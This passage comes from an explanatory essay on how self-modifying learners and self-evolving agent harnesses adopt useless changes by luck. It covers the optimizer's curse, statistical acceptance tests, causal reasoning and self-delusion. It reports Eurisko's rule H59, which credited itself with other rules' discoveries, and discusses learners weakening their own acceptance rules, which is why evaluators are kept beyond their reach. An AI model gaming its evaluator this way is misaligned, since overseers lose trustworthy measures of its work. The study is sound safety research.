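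Lenat helped correct Eurisko's errors. About every 12 hours of running time, he reviewed its work, removed rules he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the tournament win. Whenever Eurisko tried to change its own control code, it introduced a bug.

### Picking the luckiest change

Even an evaluator that no rule can manipulate will favour useless changes if it scores enough of them. Suppose a learner passes 50 per cent of its tasks and tries 20 changes, none of which has any effect. It scores each one in a separate run of 100 tasks. By chance, the number of passes varies with a standard deviation of

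√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5

The highest of 20 such scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations, or 9.3 points, above the true rate, so the best change seems to raise the pass rate from 50 to about 59 per cent. There is a 44 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 reaches 60. On another 100 tasks, the winning change's expected score is 50.

The table gives the average false gain of the best-looking change when no change has any effect.

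| Changes tried | 100 tasks each | 1,000 tasks each | 10,000 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 points | 1.8 points | 0.6 points |
| 20 | 9.3 points | 3.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points | 4.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 16.2 points | 5.1 points | 1.6 points |

Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. Trying more changes makes it worse, although the growth is slow.

Smith and Winkler described the general problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). If people choose the option with the highest estimated value, its true value will on average be lower than the estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. They recommend moving each estimate towards the value expected before the test. For example, suppose the true effects of changes average zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 5. The learner should then expect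 only 2²/(2² + 5²), or 14 per cent, of any measured gain to be real, so a measured gain of 9.3 points implies an expected true gain of 1.3.

Adopting a useless change may do no harm at first, but it can block later improvements. Suppose the learner records the winner's score of 59 and requires the next change to beat it. A change that truly raises the pass rate to 55 per cent will beat 59 only about 18 per cent of the time. If the learner instead retests its current version alongside every new candidate, the lucky score soon stops affecting which changes it adopts.

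Recent systems face this problem when they revise a language model's *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) divides these systems into those that build on the best version so far, those that keep an archive of varied versions, and those that balance several goals. All three kinds select versions by measured performance, so they can overfit or lose earlier abilities.

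*Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) compared several methods for improving harnesses. Two of them, Self-Harness and Meta-Harness, scored below the original harness in 12 of 24 combinations of harness and benchmark, by about ten points at worst. Self-Harness ran the most tests but did not get the best results. The paper concludes that trying more candidates creates more chances to accept a harmful one.

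Self-Harness tests its changes partly on held-out tasks, which it does not use to develop them. According to *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it accepts a change if total performance rises on either the development tasks or the held-out tasks and falls on neither. But a useless change is about as likely to raise a score as to lower it. If the two scores vary independently, about one useless change in four will pass, and there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one in ten will. Luck could therefore explain some of the bad results, although overfitting could too. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a study of robot agents in which a single lucky run could get a revision adopted.

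### The success-story algorithm

A learner can also keep judging a change after adopting it. Jürgen Schmidhuber and his colleagues designed the *success-story algorithm* for this purpose in the 1990s. It works as follows:

1. Before each change to itself, the learner records the time, its total reward so far and the information it would need to undo the change.
2. At later checkpoints, it calculates its average reward per unit of time since the start and since each change still in force.
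3. It checks that these averages increase from the start to the latest change.
4. If they don't, it undoes the latest change and checks again, repeating this until the averages are in order.

Suppose the learner has earned a total reward of 20 by time 100. It made one change at time 60, when its total was 10, and another at time 90, when its total was 18.

| Measured from | Reward since then | Time since then | Average |
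|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Change at time 60 | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |
| Change at time 90 | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |

The average since time 90 is lower than the average since time 60, so the learner undoes the change at time 90. It then compares the remaining two averages and keeps the change at time 60 because 0.25 exceeds 0.20.

In effect, the learner keeps a change only if it earns more per unit of time after the change than in the period just before it. The learner earned 8 units between times 60 and 90, an average of 0.27 per unit of time, so it would have kept the change made at time 90 only if its average afterward had been higher than that.

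A lucky streak can pass this test because a recent change has only a short record. Suppose the learner had instead earned 4 units between times 90 and 100, for a total of 22. The averages would be 0.22 since the start, 0.30 since time 60 and 0.40 since time 90, so both changes would stay. If the learner then earned only 8 more units by time 140, the averages would be:

- since the start: 30/140 = 0.21
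- since time 60: 20/80 = 0.25
- since time 90: 12/50 = 0.24

The learner would now undo the change made at time 90. The four lucky units still count, but they are spread over 50 units of time instead of ten. A useless change can survive for a while by luck, but its survival becomes less likely as ordinary results accumulate.

The algorithm is much less effective against a steady trend. If rewards keep rising for outside reasons, every change will seem to help, just as every routine seemed to work for Levitt and March's firm in a boom. If rewards fall for outside reasons, the learner will undo useful changes. The learner compares rewards before and after a change, whereas contingency is the difference between rewards with and without the change under the same conditions. Switching a change on and off at random times would come closer to measuring contingency.

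In *Goedel Machines*, Schmidhuber writes that the surviving changes represent "a lifelong success history". He reports that learners using the algorithm solved a complex task in which they could observe only part of their surroundings. He also acknowledges that the algorithm evaluates changes by their past results and does not necessarily favour the provably best ones. He sees a similar drawback in Eurisko.

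### Proofs and statistical tests

Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, proposed in 2003, is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. It makes a change only after proving, from axioms about itself and its environment, that making the change now is more useful than keeping its current code and continuing to search for a better change.

A run of good results can justify a change to a Gödel machine only if its axioms make those results relevant evidence. The axioms can include probabilities, so the environment doesn't have to be predictable. But if the axioms describe the environment falsely, a valid proof can still support a useless change. Proofs that justify a change are also very hard to find for complex learning systems.

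*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The learner may search for promising changes by any method, but before adopting one it must freeze the new version and compare it with the current one on fresh data. Because these data played no part in choosing the new version, any luck that helped it get chosen does not carry over to the test.

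One form of the test resembles a series of bets. The learner starts with a stake of 1. The stake grows by half when only the new version solves a task, shrinks by half when only the old version does, and otherwise stays the same. If the new version is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. The learner can therefore check the stake after every task and adopt the change if it reaches 40, which takes ten wins if there are no losses.

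A learner that tests many changes also needs a limit on its total risk. If it accepted each useless change with a probability of 5 per cent, it would have an 87 per cent chance of accepting at least one out of 40. Wu and colleagues therefore divide a fixed risk among all the tests. With a total of 5 per cent, for example, the risk allowed for test number k can be

0.05 / [k(k + 1)]

This gives 2.5 per cent for the first test, 0.83 for the second and 0.42 for the third. The total never exceeds 5 per cent, however many tests follow, so if the tests' assumptions hold, the chance of ever adopting a change that brings no improvement is at most 5 per cent.

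Wu and colleagues tried this on a program that had to choose how finely to divide an interval when calculating 36 integrals. They simulated 2,000 runs, each with 40 proposed changes. When the program relied on a quick check of eight tasks, 76.5 per cent of runs included at least one adopted change that brought no improvement, and all of those runs included a harmful change. With the full test, the program adopted no such changes in any of the 2,000 runs. But the average final success rate rose only from 75.8 to 77.7 per cent, and the full test needed about 8.9 times as many comparisons.

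When the program had to calculate the integrals more precisely, the quick check made no errors, so the full test added work without improving the result. In both cases, a simpler test with a 5 per cent risk for each change performed as well as the full test with less work.

In a second set of simulations, which mixed useful, useless and harmful changes, dividing the total risk did reduce errors. Between 0.15 and 0.20 per cent of runs had at least one mistaken adoption, compared with 3.35 to 3.95 per cent under the simpler test. But nearly all the additional mistakes under the simpler test involved changes with no effect. The stricter test also rejected more useful changes, and its final performance was lower in all four settings, so keeping out every harmless superstition can reduce performance more than the superstitions would.

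Small improvements take especially many comparisons to confirm. Under a formula that Wu and colleagues give for a related test, about 9,500 paired comparisons are enough for a 90 per cent chance of accepting a true improvement of five percentage points, if the allowed risk is 2.5 per cent. For an improvement of one point, the formula gives 25 times as many.

They also tested the method on an image classifier. In each of two rounds, they trained three copies of the current classifier at different learning rates and picked the copy that did best on development images. The first round's pick gained 11.7 points on those images and 11.9 in the confirmation test, so it became the new classifier. The second round's pick gained 0.43 points on the development images but lost 0.02 in the confirmation test, so they kept the existing classifier. On another set of images, the rejected copy was ahead by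 only 0.04 points. This fits the selection problem, though a gain as small as 0.43 points could have vanished on new images for other reasons.

When a real agent adopts a change, that change can alter the tasks and results that later tests depend on, which complicates the statistics. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) adjusts the test for this and leaves the agent unchanged when the evidence is doubtful. The individual statistical methods have established guarantees, but the paper does not prove that they are safe together when the agent itself proposes the changes.

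### Coding agents that revise themselves

Some coding agents rewrite parts of their own harness while the underlying language model stays fixed. Cai and colleagues describe several. SICA rewrites its own code to do better on its tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine uses evidence from failed tasks to improve its tools and ways of working, and HGM improves the search through successive versions. Despite its name, the Darwin Gödel Machine evaluates changes by test results and does not require proofs.

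A rising benchmark score doesn't show that such an agent has found a better procedure, because every revision also gives it another attempt at the tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line. They allowed each of four methods five attempts per task:

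- *parallel sampling* makes five independent attempts with the original harness
- *sequential refinement* keeps the harness but revises each attempt in light of the one before
- *harness evolution* revises one harness for all the tasks
- *harness scaling* revises the harness separately for each task

The table gives average success rates for the three models. For the first column, the agents received no test results, so they had to judge their own work. For the second, they received automatic test results, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts succeeded.

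| Method | Without test results | With test results, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 85.6 |

When the agents judged themselves, harness evolution brought no average benefit over a single attempt with the original harness, which succeeded about 68 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3 to 69.7 per cent. When they had test results, harness evolution reached 79.0 per cent over five attempts. Most of the apparent gain came from trying several times, since a single attempt under the method succeeded only 69.7 per cent of the time, against 67.6 per cent for the original harness.

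The results were better on long games, where agents had to adapt to unfamiliar rules and received detailed feedback. With the same budget, revising the harness for each game outperformed sequential refinement by 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11 per cent on the games in EdgeBench. In the command-line tasks, the original harness was already good and the feedback gave the agent less information about what to change.

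A change can also fix one group of tasks while damaging another. Cai and colleagues calculate how large the benefit must be to outweigh the possible damage. Let Z be the share of tasks the agent currently fails, and let δ be the largest average change that the designers will allow on tasks it already solves. If λ is the contribution of the failed tasks to the overall improvement, the change is certain to help when

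λ > (1 − Z) · δ

Suppose the agent fails 40 per cent of tasks and δ is 5 points. The failed tasks must then add more than 0.6 × 5 = 3 points to the overall score, so performance on them must rise by more than 3 / 0.4 = 7.5 points on average. The learner has only estimates of these numbers, so the rule adds a margin for error.

This caution limits how far the agent can improve. If δ is 5 points, the margin for error is 2 points and every task either succeeds or fails, no further change can pass the rule once the failure rate drops to about 6.7 per cent. Fixing the few remaining failures could not outweigh the possible damage that the rule allows for. Cai and colleagues therefore propose measuring the actual losses from each candidate change instead of assuming the worst. They also construct a case in which a first change improves performance but damages the procedure that generates later changes,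 leaving the agent unable to produce any more acceptable ones.

Few of these tests identify why a change helped. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) calls for causal evidence about each change, tests for lost abilities and a way to undo mistakes. A statistical test can correctly show that a revision helps even if part of the revision does nothing. Finding the useless part requires testing the revision without it, as the EvoReplay method does for evolved programs.

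### Keeping the ability to learn

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when a learner can change itself without losing the ability to learn from a limited amount of data. Their answer depends on the learner's *capacity*, the variety of patterns it can fit. They measure capacity by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way.

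One of their examples is a learner that sorts points on a line into two classes by whether a polynomial is positive or negative at each point. Polynomials of degree up to d can change sign at any chosen set of up to d places, which is enough to fit every labelling of d + 1 points. With degree 19, the learner can fit 20 points perfectly even if someone labelled them by tossing a coin, but it would still be right only half the time on new points. A learner that keeps raising the degree to fit its data better can end up with a perfect fit that predicts no better than chance, although each change seemed to help.

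Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that a learner keeps a general guarantee of learning from enough data if and only if the combined capacity of all the rules it could reach by changing itself is finite. Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough, because the versions together may be able to fit far more patterns than any one of them.

They propose accepting a change only if it stays within a capacity limit set in advance and satisfies

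measured error of new version ≤ measured error of old version − (2ε + τ)

Here ε is the largest likely measurement error and τ is the smallest improvement worth having. If ε is 2 points and τ is 1, the new version must appear at least 5 points better. Even if the test underestimates the new version's error by 2 points and overestimates the old version's by 2, the true improvement is still at least 1 point. Requiring a minimum improvement also limits the number of changes. A learner that starts with an error of 30 per cent, when the best achievable is 10 per cent, can accept no more than 20 changes of at least 1 point each.

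These results are theoretical, and many modern systems with very large capacity learn well in practice. The guarantee also assumes that the training and test data come independently from one unchanging source. The maze agents in Suau's experiments broke this assumption by settling on a route, and a self-modifying learner can break it by changing how it gathers data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin say that such cases need different statistical methods.

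The acceptance rule must also be protected from the learner. If the learner can weaken the rule, doing so may raise its score, and a second rule to guard the first would need protection too. Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest making the rule permanent, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to it to preserve the capacity limit, but they do not claim to have solved the problem. Wu and colleagues keep the evaluator, the confirmation data and the record of past tests beyond the learner's reach. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) likewise puts all its safeguards in parts that the agent cannot modify, much as Lenat did after finding H59.

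Protecting an evaluator from edits also stops the learner from repairing it, so a test that rewards the wrong thing will continue to do so. The system in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) may edit its local evaluator, but only when that evaluator's results diverge from those of a real-world evaluator. It applies stricter rules to these edits than to changes in the guidance it gives itself, so it may sometimes reject a useful repair.

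## The argument that causal inference removes superstition

The learners described so far strengthen whatever came before a good result, whether an act, a way of generating candidates or a change to their own code. A learner that worked out what caused the result might avoid superstition altogether. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a detailed case for such a learner in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which proposes a design for an AI that would keep the goal of helping people while it rewrote itself.

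### Feedback by reasoning

Yudkowsky argues that pain works as automatic negative feedback in animals. When something in the mind leads to harm, pain makes it less likely to happen again. Evolution had to build feedback this way because general reasoning came much later. A system that can already reason could apply feedback deliberately.

His example is an AI that gets distracted while crossing a room and trips on a banana peel. It reasons that the distraction caused the fall. It then gives more priority to the routines that had suggested watching the floor, and less to those that distracted it. It can also spend time improving a routine that failed but came close, whereas simple reward learning would only weaken that routine. The AI assigns credit based on its explanation of what happened, and uses closeness in time only as a clue.

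The same idea applies to how the AI values its acts. In this design, an act gets its value only from the AI's final goals, and only through a link that the AI believes to be causal. The AI must believe in a positive contingency, meaning that the act makes the goal more likely, and not just that the two tend to occur together. If later evidence weakens that belief, the act loses value immediately, without a separate process of unlearning.

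This kind of reasoning can be called *general inference*. The reasoner weighs explicit rival explanations, including coincidence, and can apply its conclusions in any situation.

### The lightning example

Yudkowsky imagines an AI with a camera, a microphone and control of a computer monitor. Its goal is to produce a loud noise. One night it observes a thunderstorm. Flashes of a certain colour come shortly before loud noises, and brighter flashes are followed sooner by louder noises. The AI also knows that it can produce a small flash by changing its monitor's display.

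It gives a probability of 80 per cent to the explanation that flashes cause noise 95 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent to the explanation that something else causes both the flashes and the noise. It gains 100 points for a loud noise and loses 1 for flashing the monitor.

Let h be the AI's confidence that flashes cause noise. If they do, a flash brings noise with a chance of 0.95. If they do not, noise comes only if real lightning happens to strike, and Yudkowsky puts the chance of that at 1 per cent. The chance of noise is then 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095, the same as without a flash. So the contingency the AI expects is

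h × (0.95 − 0.0095) = 0.9405h

and the net value of a flash is

100 × 0.9405h − 1 = 94.05h − 1

At h = 0.8 this is 74.24, so the AI flashes its monitor. No noise follows.

Out of 100 possible cases, the AI had expected flashes to cause noise in 80. It would have heard the noise in 76 of those and silence in the other four. In the 20 cases where flashes don't cause noise, it expected only silence. The AI heard silence, so 24 cases remain, and flashes cause noise in four of them. Its confidence that flashes cause noise therefore falls from 80% to 4/24, or about 17%.

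| | Confidence that flashes cause noise | Net value of another flash |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first flash | 80 per cent | 74.24 |
| After one silent flash | 16.7 per cent | 14.68 |
| After two silent flashes | 0.99 per cent | −0.07 |

A flash is worthwhile only while the AI's confidence in the link is above about 1.06 per cent, so the AI stops after two attempts. If it had believed in the link because of some broader theory, it would become less confident in that theory too.

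Yudkowsky contrasts this with a system in which value spreads by association. Such a system would come to value flashes because they accompany thunder, and would keep flashing its monitor without noticing that no noise came.

This test is easier than the one Skinner set his pigeons, because no reward ever follows the useless act. Suppose instead that thunder happens to follow the first flash, and that the AI cannot tell that real lightning caused it. (In the original example, the extra brightness would give this away.) The noise is 100 times as likely if flashes cause noise as if they don't, so the AI's confidence that they do rises from 80 to 99.75 per cent. Four silent flashes in a row then bring that confidence below the threshold. The coincidence misleads the AI, but it only raises the number of failures needed from two to four. A reward-inaction learner would never make this correction,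 because failures do not change its policy.

The AI corrects its false belief quickly here because the belief predicts success nearly every time. Yudkowsky also considers a belief that predicts success only once in a thousand tries. An AI that starts 98 per cent sure of it needs 1,694 straight failures before its confidence drops to 90 per cent, and 8,483 before it drops to 1 per cent. He presents this as an advantage because it lets an AI persist with curiosity, which rarely brings a benefit but sometimes brings an enormous one. But an AI would be just as slow to abandon a false belief that a ritual works once in a thousand tries.

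### Habits and foresight

A system that reasons may still form habits to save time. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a programmer asks an AI the time every day for eight weeks, always between 6.22 and 6.53 in the evening. The AI gets used to answering "six" for the hour. One day the programmer asks at 7.13, and the AI replies that it is 6.13.

The habit of saying "six" resembles the rule that Suau's maze agents learned, to choose a goal by position instead of by the signal. For eight weeks, the habit was as accurate as reading the clock, so nothing exposed the difference. Yudkowsky answers that the AI would regard such a habit as a defect, because an answer that ignores the situation will eventually be wrong. The AI could record why it adopted each shortcut and drop it when the reason no longer applied. It could also predict where a habit would fail, or check a habitual answer quickly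 before giving it.

He allows one serious exception. Habit could cause a catastrophic failure if it influences the AI's decisions about changing its own goal system, so he wants the AI to make every such decision consciously and to look far ahead at the consequences.

Yudkowsky attributes Eurisko's troubles to a lack of this foresight. He describes the program as a low-intelligence search, better than evolution's blind mutations but unable to predict what a change to its code would do. He argues that a moderately capable AI would see that a rule like H59, which credited itself with other rules' discoveries, was bad for the AI's goals. Until an AI can make such predictions, it should not modify its goal system.

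Foresight works better against that kind of fault than against superstition. Anyone who read H59's code could see that it would raise its own score without discovering anything. But reading a rule that gives faster animals darker coats would not show whether dark coats help. Finding that out takes evidence, so the case for general inference depends mainly on how the reasoner handles evidence.

### What the argument assumes

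For general inference to remove superstition, four things must be true:

1. The reasoner holds its belief that an act causes reward apart from its tendency to perform the act, and does not take its own act as evidence for the belief.
2. Its initial probabilities leave room for coincidence.
3. Its behaviour yields data that separate the rival explanations.
4. Coincidence does not change the procedure by which it weighs evidence.

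The lightning system satisfies all four premises. It assigned a 20 per cent probability to a common cause from the start, and flashing without thunder was a test that could separate the two explanations. The other two premises concern the reasoning itself. A reasoner that meets only those two can keep a false belief even if it reasons soundly, as the next section explains.

### Taking one's own act as evidence

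A program that learns by imitation can violate the first premise even if its arithmetic is correct. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call the result *self-delusion* and illustrate it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and opens a box. In their example the expert is always right, but they note that the problem also arises with a fallible expert, so the expert here picks the right box 90 per cent of the time. A program learns to predict what happens from records that show the expert's choices and their results but not what the expert knew.

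The program predicts well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a 50 per cent chance of holding the prize. If the expert opens box 1, the chance that the prize is there becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Now the program has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random. It then treats its pick as if the expert had made it, and its confidence in that box rises from 50 to 90 per cent, as it would have for the other box. The true chance is still 50 per cent, because the prize's location influenced the expert's choice but not the program's.

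The remedy is to treat the program's own act as an intervention, using the same *do* operator as in the definition of policy confounding. Let θ be the hidden state of affairs, a the act and o the result. Ordinary updating multiplies three terms:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The causal version omits the middle one:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The omitted term is the evidence that the act would provide if someone who knew θ had chosen it. Without this term, the program's confidence stays at 50 per cent until it opens the box. The program can learn from the effects of its acts but not from having chosen them.

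Self-delusion does more damage when the program acts repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues give an example with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows which machine is best chooses it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A program imitating this expert initially gives each machine a 20 per cent chance of being the best.

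Suppose the program tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should make machine 3 a third as likely to be the best, relative to each of the others. But if the program treats its own choice as the expert's, it also makes machine 3 six times as likely. Together, the two changes double machine 3's relative odds, so the program's belief that it is the best rises from 20 to 33 per cent after a loss. With the causal correction, it would have fallen to about 8 per cent.

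In a typical run of four plays, an inferior machine pays out once. The four results alone should divide its relative odds by nine, but a program that also counts its own choices as evidence multiplies them by 144. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of such a program. In one, it chose machine 3 on 19 of 20 plays and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. In another, it settled mostly on machine 2. In all three runs with the correction, the program tried several machines and came to favour machine 1.

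This differs from Skinner's process because the act can grow stronger without any reward. The program has explicit beliefs about which machine is best and updates them by a valid formula, yet it sticks with one machine more persistently than a simple learner that repeats whatever was rewarded.

### How far the causal remedy goes

The correction requires knowing what causes what. If the prize were placed in whichever box the program picked, the pick would be good evidence of where the prize was, and ignoring it would be a mistake. The argument therefore assumes that an act gives no evidence about causes that had no influence on it. Self-delusion does little harm when the program can observe nearly everything the expert could, because the program then has little left to infer from the choice.

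Teaching a program the distinction is difficult. Ortega and colleagues propose having it act first and then asking the expert what they would have done in its place. Recordings don't allow this, because a recording stops applying once the program acts differently from the expert. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) shows that a program can learn the corrected policy from recordings under added assumptions, including that the hidden factor stays the same throughout each interaction.

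More recordings of the same kind don't help. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on the trades of an expert with private information. Every purchase and sale in the data made a profit, so the model predicts a profit from any trade it makes, however many trades it was trained on. In a parallel example, a language model is asked who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The name is now part of the text it is continuing, so it writes the rest as if Maxwell were known to be the author.

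Douglas and colleagues describe a related mistake, in which a model treats its own action as evidence about what it will do next. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, while starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners started with a heart, because most players who started with a diamond later chose a heart and lost. A model trained on these players and asked to act like a winner therefore usually starts with a heart. But if it started with a diamond, it would choose diamonds in the remaining rounds and win.

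They prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own acts and their results removes self-delusion and leads to the best policy in the limit, and they show improvements in simple games. The retraining data must include the results of the acts, because, as Ortega and colleagues warn, a language model retrained on its own text alone would only confirm its delusions. But retraining on results also brings back the loop in which lucky rewards strengthen useless acts, so in practice the method needs enough exploration and data to average out luck.

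Language models show a comparable weakness in long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model makes more mistakes when its context contains its earlier ones. Asking the model to check its work did not fully solve the problem, but showing it less of its history helped. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the same research found that larger models were no less affected, but that letting models reason before answering removed the effect. A model might be treating its earlier errors as evidence that it is imitating someone careless, as in the card game, though the experiments do not establish this.

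Some agents are deliberately designed to break the rule that one's own acts are not evidence. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) form beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, and update those beliefs on their own acts as well as their observations. This lets them account for other agents that are forming beliefs about them. Such an agent would still need to distinguish evidence about itself from evidence about the prize when it updates on its own choice.

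### When belief does not control the act

The first premise separates belief from the tendency to act, but the argument also requires that the tendency depend on the belief. This happens automatically in Yudkowsky's design, which calculates an act's value from beliefs, but it isn't guaranteed in a trained neural network.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied this in gpt-oss-20b, a language model that had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a certain direction and moved that way anyway. Across 3,194 decisions, they used the model's internal activity to estimate its beliefs, and its choices to estimate the value it placed on each position. They then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move given those beliefs.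 The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 after it reasoned.

Reasoning therefore made the model's acts match its beliefs more closely, but not completely. The numbers are rough, because even after reasoning the estimated values predicted the model's move only 45 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four moves. The wall cases are more direct evidence, but there are few of them. In such a system, evidence could correct a belief while the habit that belief once supported continued.

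### Auditing one's own reasoning

The fourth premise is the hardest for a self-modifying learner to guarantee, because the procedure that weighs evidence can itself change. If a coincidence has distorted that procedure, the learner has to use the distorted version to look for the distortion.

Yudkowsky acknowledges the circularity and thinks some of it may be unavoidable. He requires that the goal system, taken as a whole, "survive its own judgement". He is optimistic because he expects a fault in one part to conflict with the others. If programmers added a rule that the sky was green, a mature AI would detect that the rule contradicted its other knowledge and remove it. If they replaced a fast sorting method with a slow one, the AI would eventually reinvent the fast one.

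He also proposes tests with planted errors, which he calls wisdom tournaments. The AI solves a problem again under a handicap, such as false information or a missing skill, and looks for general methods that would have worked despite the handicap. This practice may better prepare it for errors that arise on their own. Running a damaged copy of itself could be dangerous, so he suggests that the AI imagine the copy's thoughts while monitoring them.

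These checks work when some undamaged part can detect the fault. Suppose the lightning system starts to assume that its microphone misses nine noises out of ten, so it keeps flashing through several silences until real thunder happens to come. It then adopts the assumption permanently because a good result followed. From then on, it treats silence as very weak evidence that flashes don't cause noise. Even if flashes did cause noise 95 per cent of the time, the system would expect to hear nothing after 90.5 per cent of them. Starting again from 80 per cent confidence, and with correct arithmetic at every step, it would need 60 silent flashes to give up, compared with two before.

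Someone could expose this error by making ten loud noises near the microphone. If the microphone missed nine in ten noises, it would have a one in ten billion chance of picking up all ten. The system could run the same test on itself and would probably accept the result. But suppose the lucky change had been a rule to disregard any result that counted against an adopted assumption. The system would then disregard the microphone test, and also any evidence against the rule.

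An outside auditor that makes mistakes can still help if its errors are independent of the learner's. Suppose the learner's own test passes 5 per cent of useless changes, and so does the auditor's test on fresh data. Only one useless change in 400 would pass both. If the auditor reuses the learner's data, the same coincidence can cause a false pass on both tests, and as many as one useless change in 20 could still get through.

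Even a slight shift to an outsider's position helped language models from 2025 correct errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct an error in their own output when they could correct the identical error from someone else. The failure rate was 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites an average of 64.5 per cent for 14 open models, which fell by 89.3 per cent when researchers added the word "Wait". These models could judge the evidence properly, but they needed a prompt to do it. The experiments involved mistakes in single answers, so they do not show whether a prompt would be enough to correct a fault in the judging procedure itself.

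### Protected tests and their cost

Coincidences in the learner's experience also cannot alter a protected evaluator, like the one in Wu and colleagues' method. Under their rules, when a change passes a test, the learner may adopt only that change. A change to the evaluator, or to what it measures, needs a separate justification. They also state that their statistics cannot make a test valid if its data are contaminated.

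Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested such protection. They let language-model agents revise their own prompts, memory and working methods over 30 rounds, using three sets of tasks and two models. They then judged the results on 300 held-out tasks for each set. When agents kept any change that raised their score on the validation tasks, an average of 45.59 per cent of those changes brought no real improvement. With the researchers' statistical test, TRUST, the figure was 2.78 per cent.

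The effect on final performance was much smaller. Agents improved by an average of 24.8 percentage points with TRUST and 23.6 without it. Agents without TRUST kept many useless changes but also many more of the good ones. TRUST accepted only 11 to 21 per cent of the changes that would have helped, depending on the tasks and model. Two versions of Wu's stricter method avoided superstitious changes largely by accepting almost no changes. One accepted none in any run, and the other accepted three in total.

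TRUST also shows how a fallible reasoner can help audit itself without controlling the outcome. A language model examines each proposed change and allocates part of a fixed error allowance to it. Promising changes get more of the allowance, so they need less evidence to pass. If the model judges badly, the agent may miss improvements, but the expected share of harmful changes stays within its limit because the model cannot increase the total allowance.

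The guarantee depends on an assumption about reused data. Agents design later changes in response to their validation results, so their scores on familiar tasks become too favourable. TRUST subtracts a correction for this. In one set of experiments, 23.3 per cent of the changes accepted without the correction brought no improvement. The share fell to 10 per cent at the standard setting and to zero at a setting three times as strong. Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right setting from the data, so people must choose it, and the guarantee no longer holds if they choose one that is too weak.

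## False beliefs that a sound reasoner can keep

A reasoner can weigh every piece of evidence correctly and still hold a false belief forever. This happens when its initial probabilities nearly rule out coincidence, or when it never acts in a way that would produce evidence against the belief. Economists and AI theorists have analyzed several such cases, and in most of them the reasoner also acts sensibly given what it believes.

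### A ritual that always works

Suppose an agent performs a small ritual in every period. The ritual subtracts 0.01 from the agent's total reward, and a reward of 1 arrives every time. The ritual may be needed for the reward, or it may be useless because the reward would come anyway. The agent assigns probability q to the ritual being needed.

While the agent keeps performing the ritual, both explanations predict a reward every time, so the rewards don't favour either one. If q starts at 60 per cent, it is still 60 per cent after a million rewards.

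One omission trial would settle the matter. If the ritual is needed, the agent loses a reward, saves the cost of the ritual once, and then goes back to performing it. If the ritual is useless, the agent saves the cost in this period and in every later one. Let c be the cost and g the *discount factor*, which is how much a reward in the next period counts compared with the same reward now. The savings add up to c + gc + g²c + …, or c/(1 − g). Omitting the ritual is worthwhile only if

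(1 − q) · c/(1 − g) > q(1 − c)

| Discount factor g | Total savings if the ritual is useless | The ritual survives if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 per cent |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 per cent |
| 0.99 | 1 | 50 per cent |
| 0.999 | 10 | 91 per cent |

At q = 60 per cent and g = 0.99, omitting the ritual has an expected gain of 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 and an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.59. Given its belief, the agent is right to continue the ritual, even though it is useless and will cost the agent 1 per cent of its income for ever.

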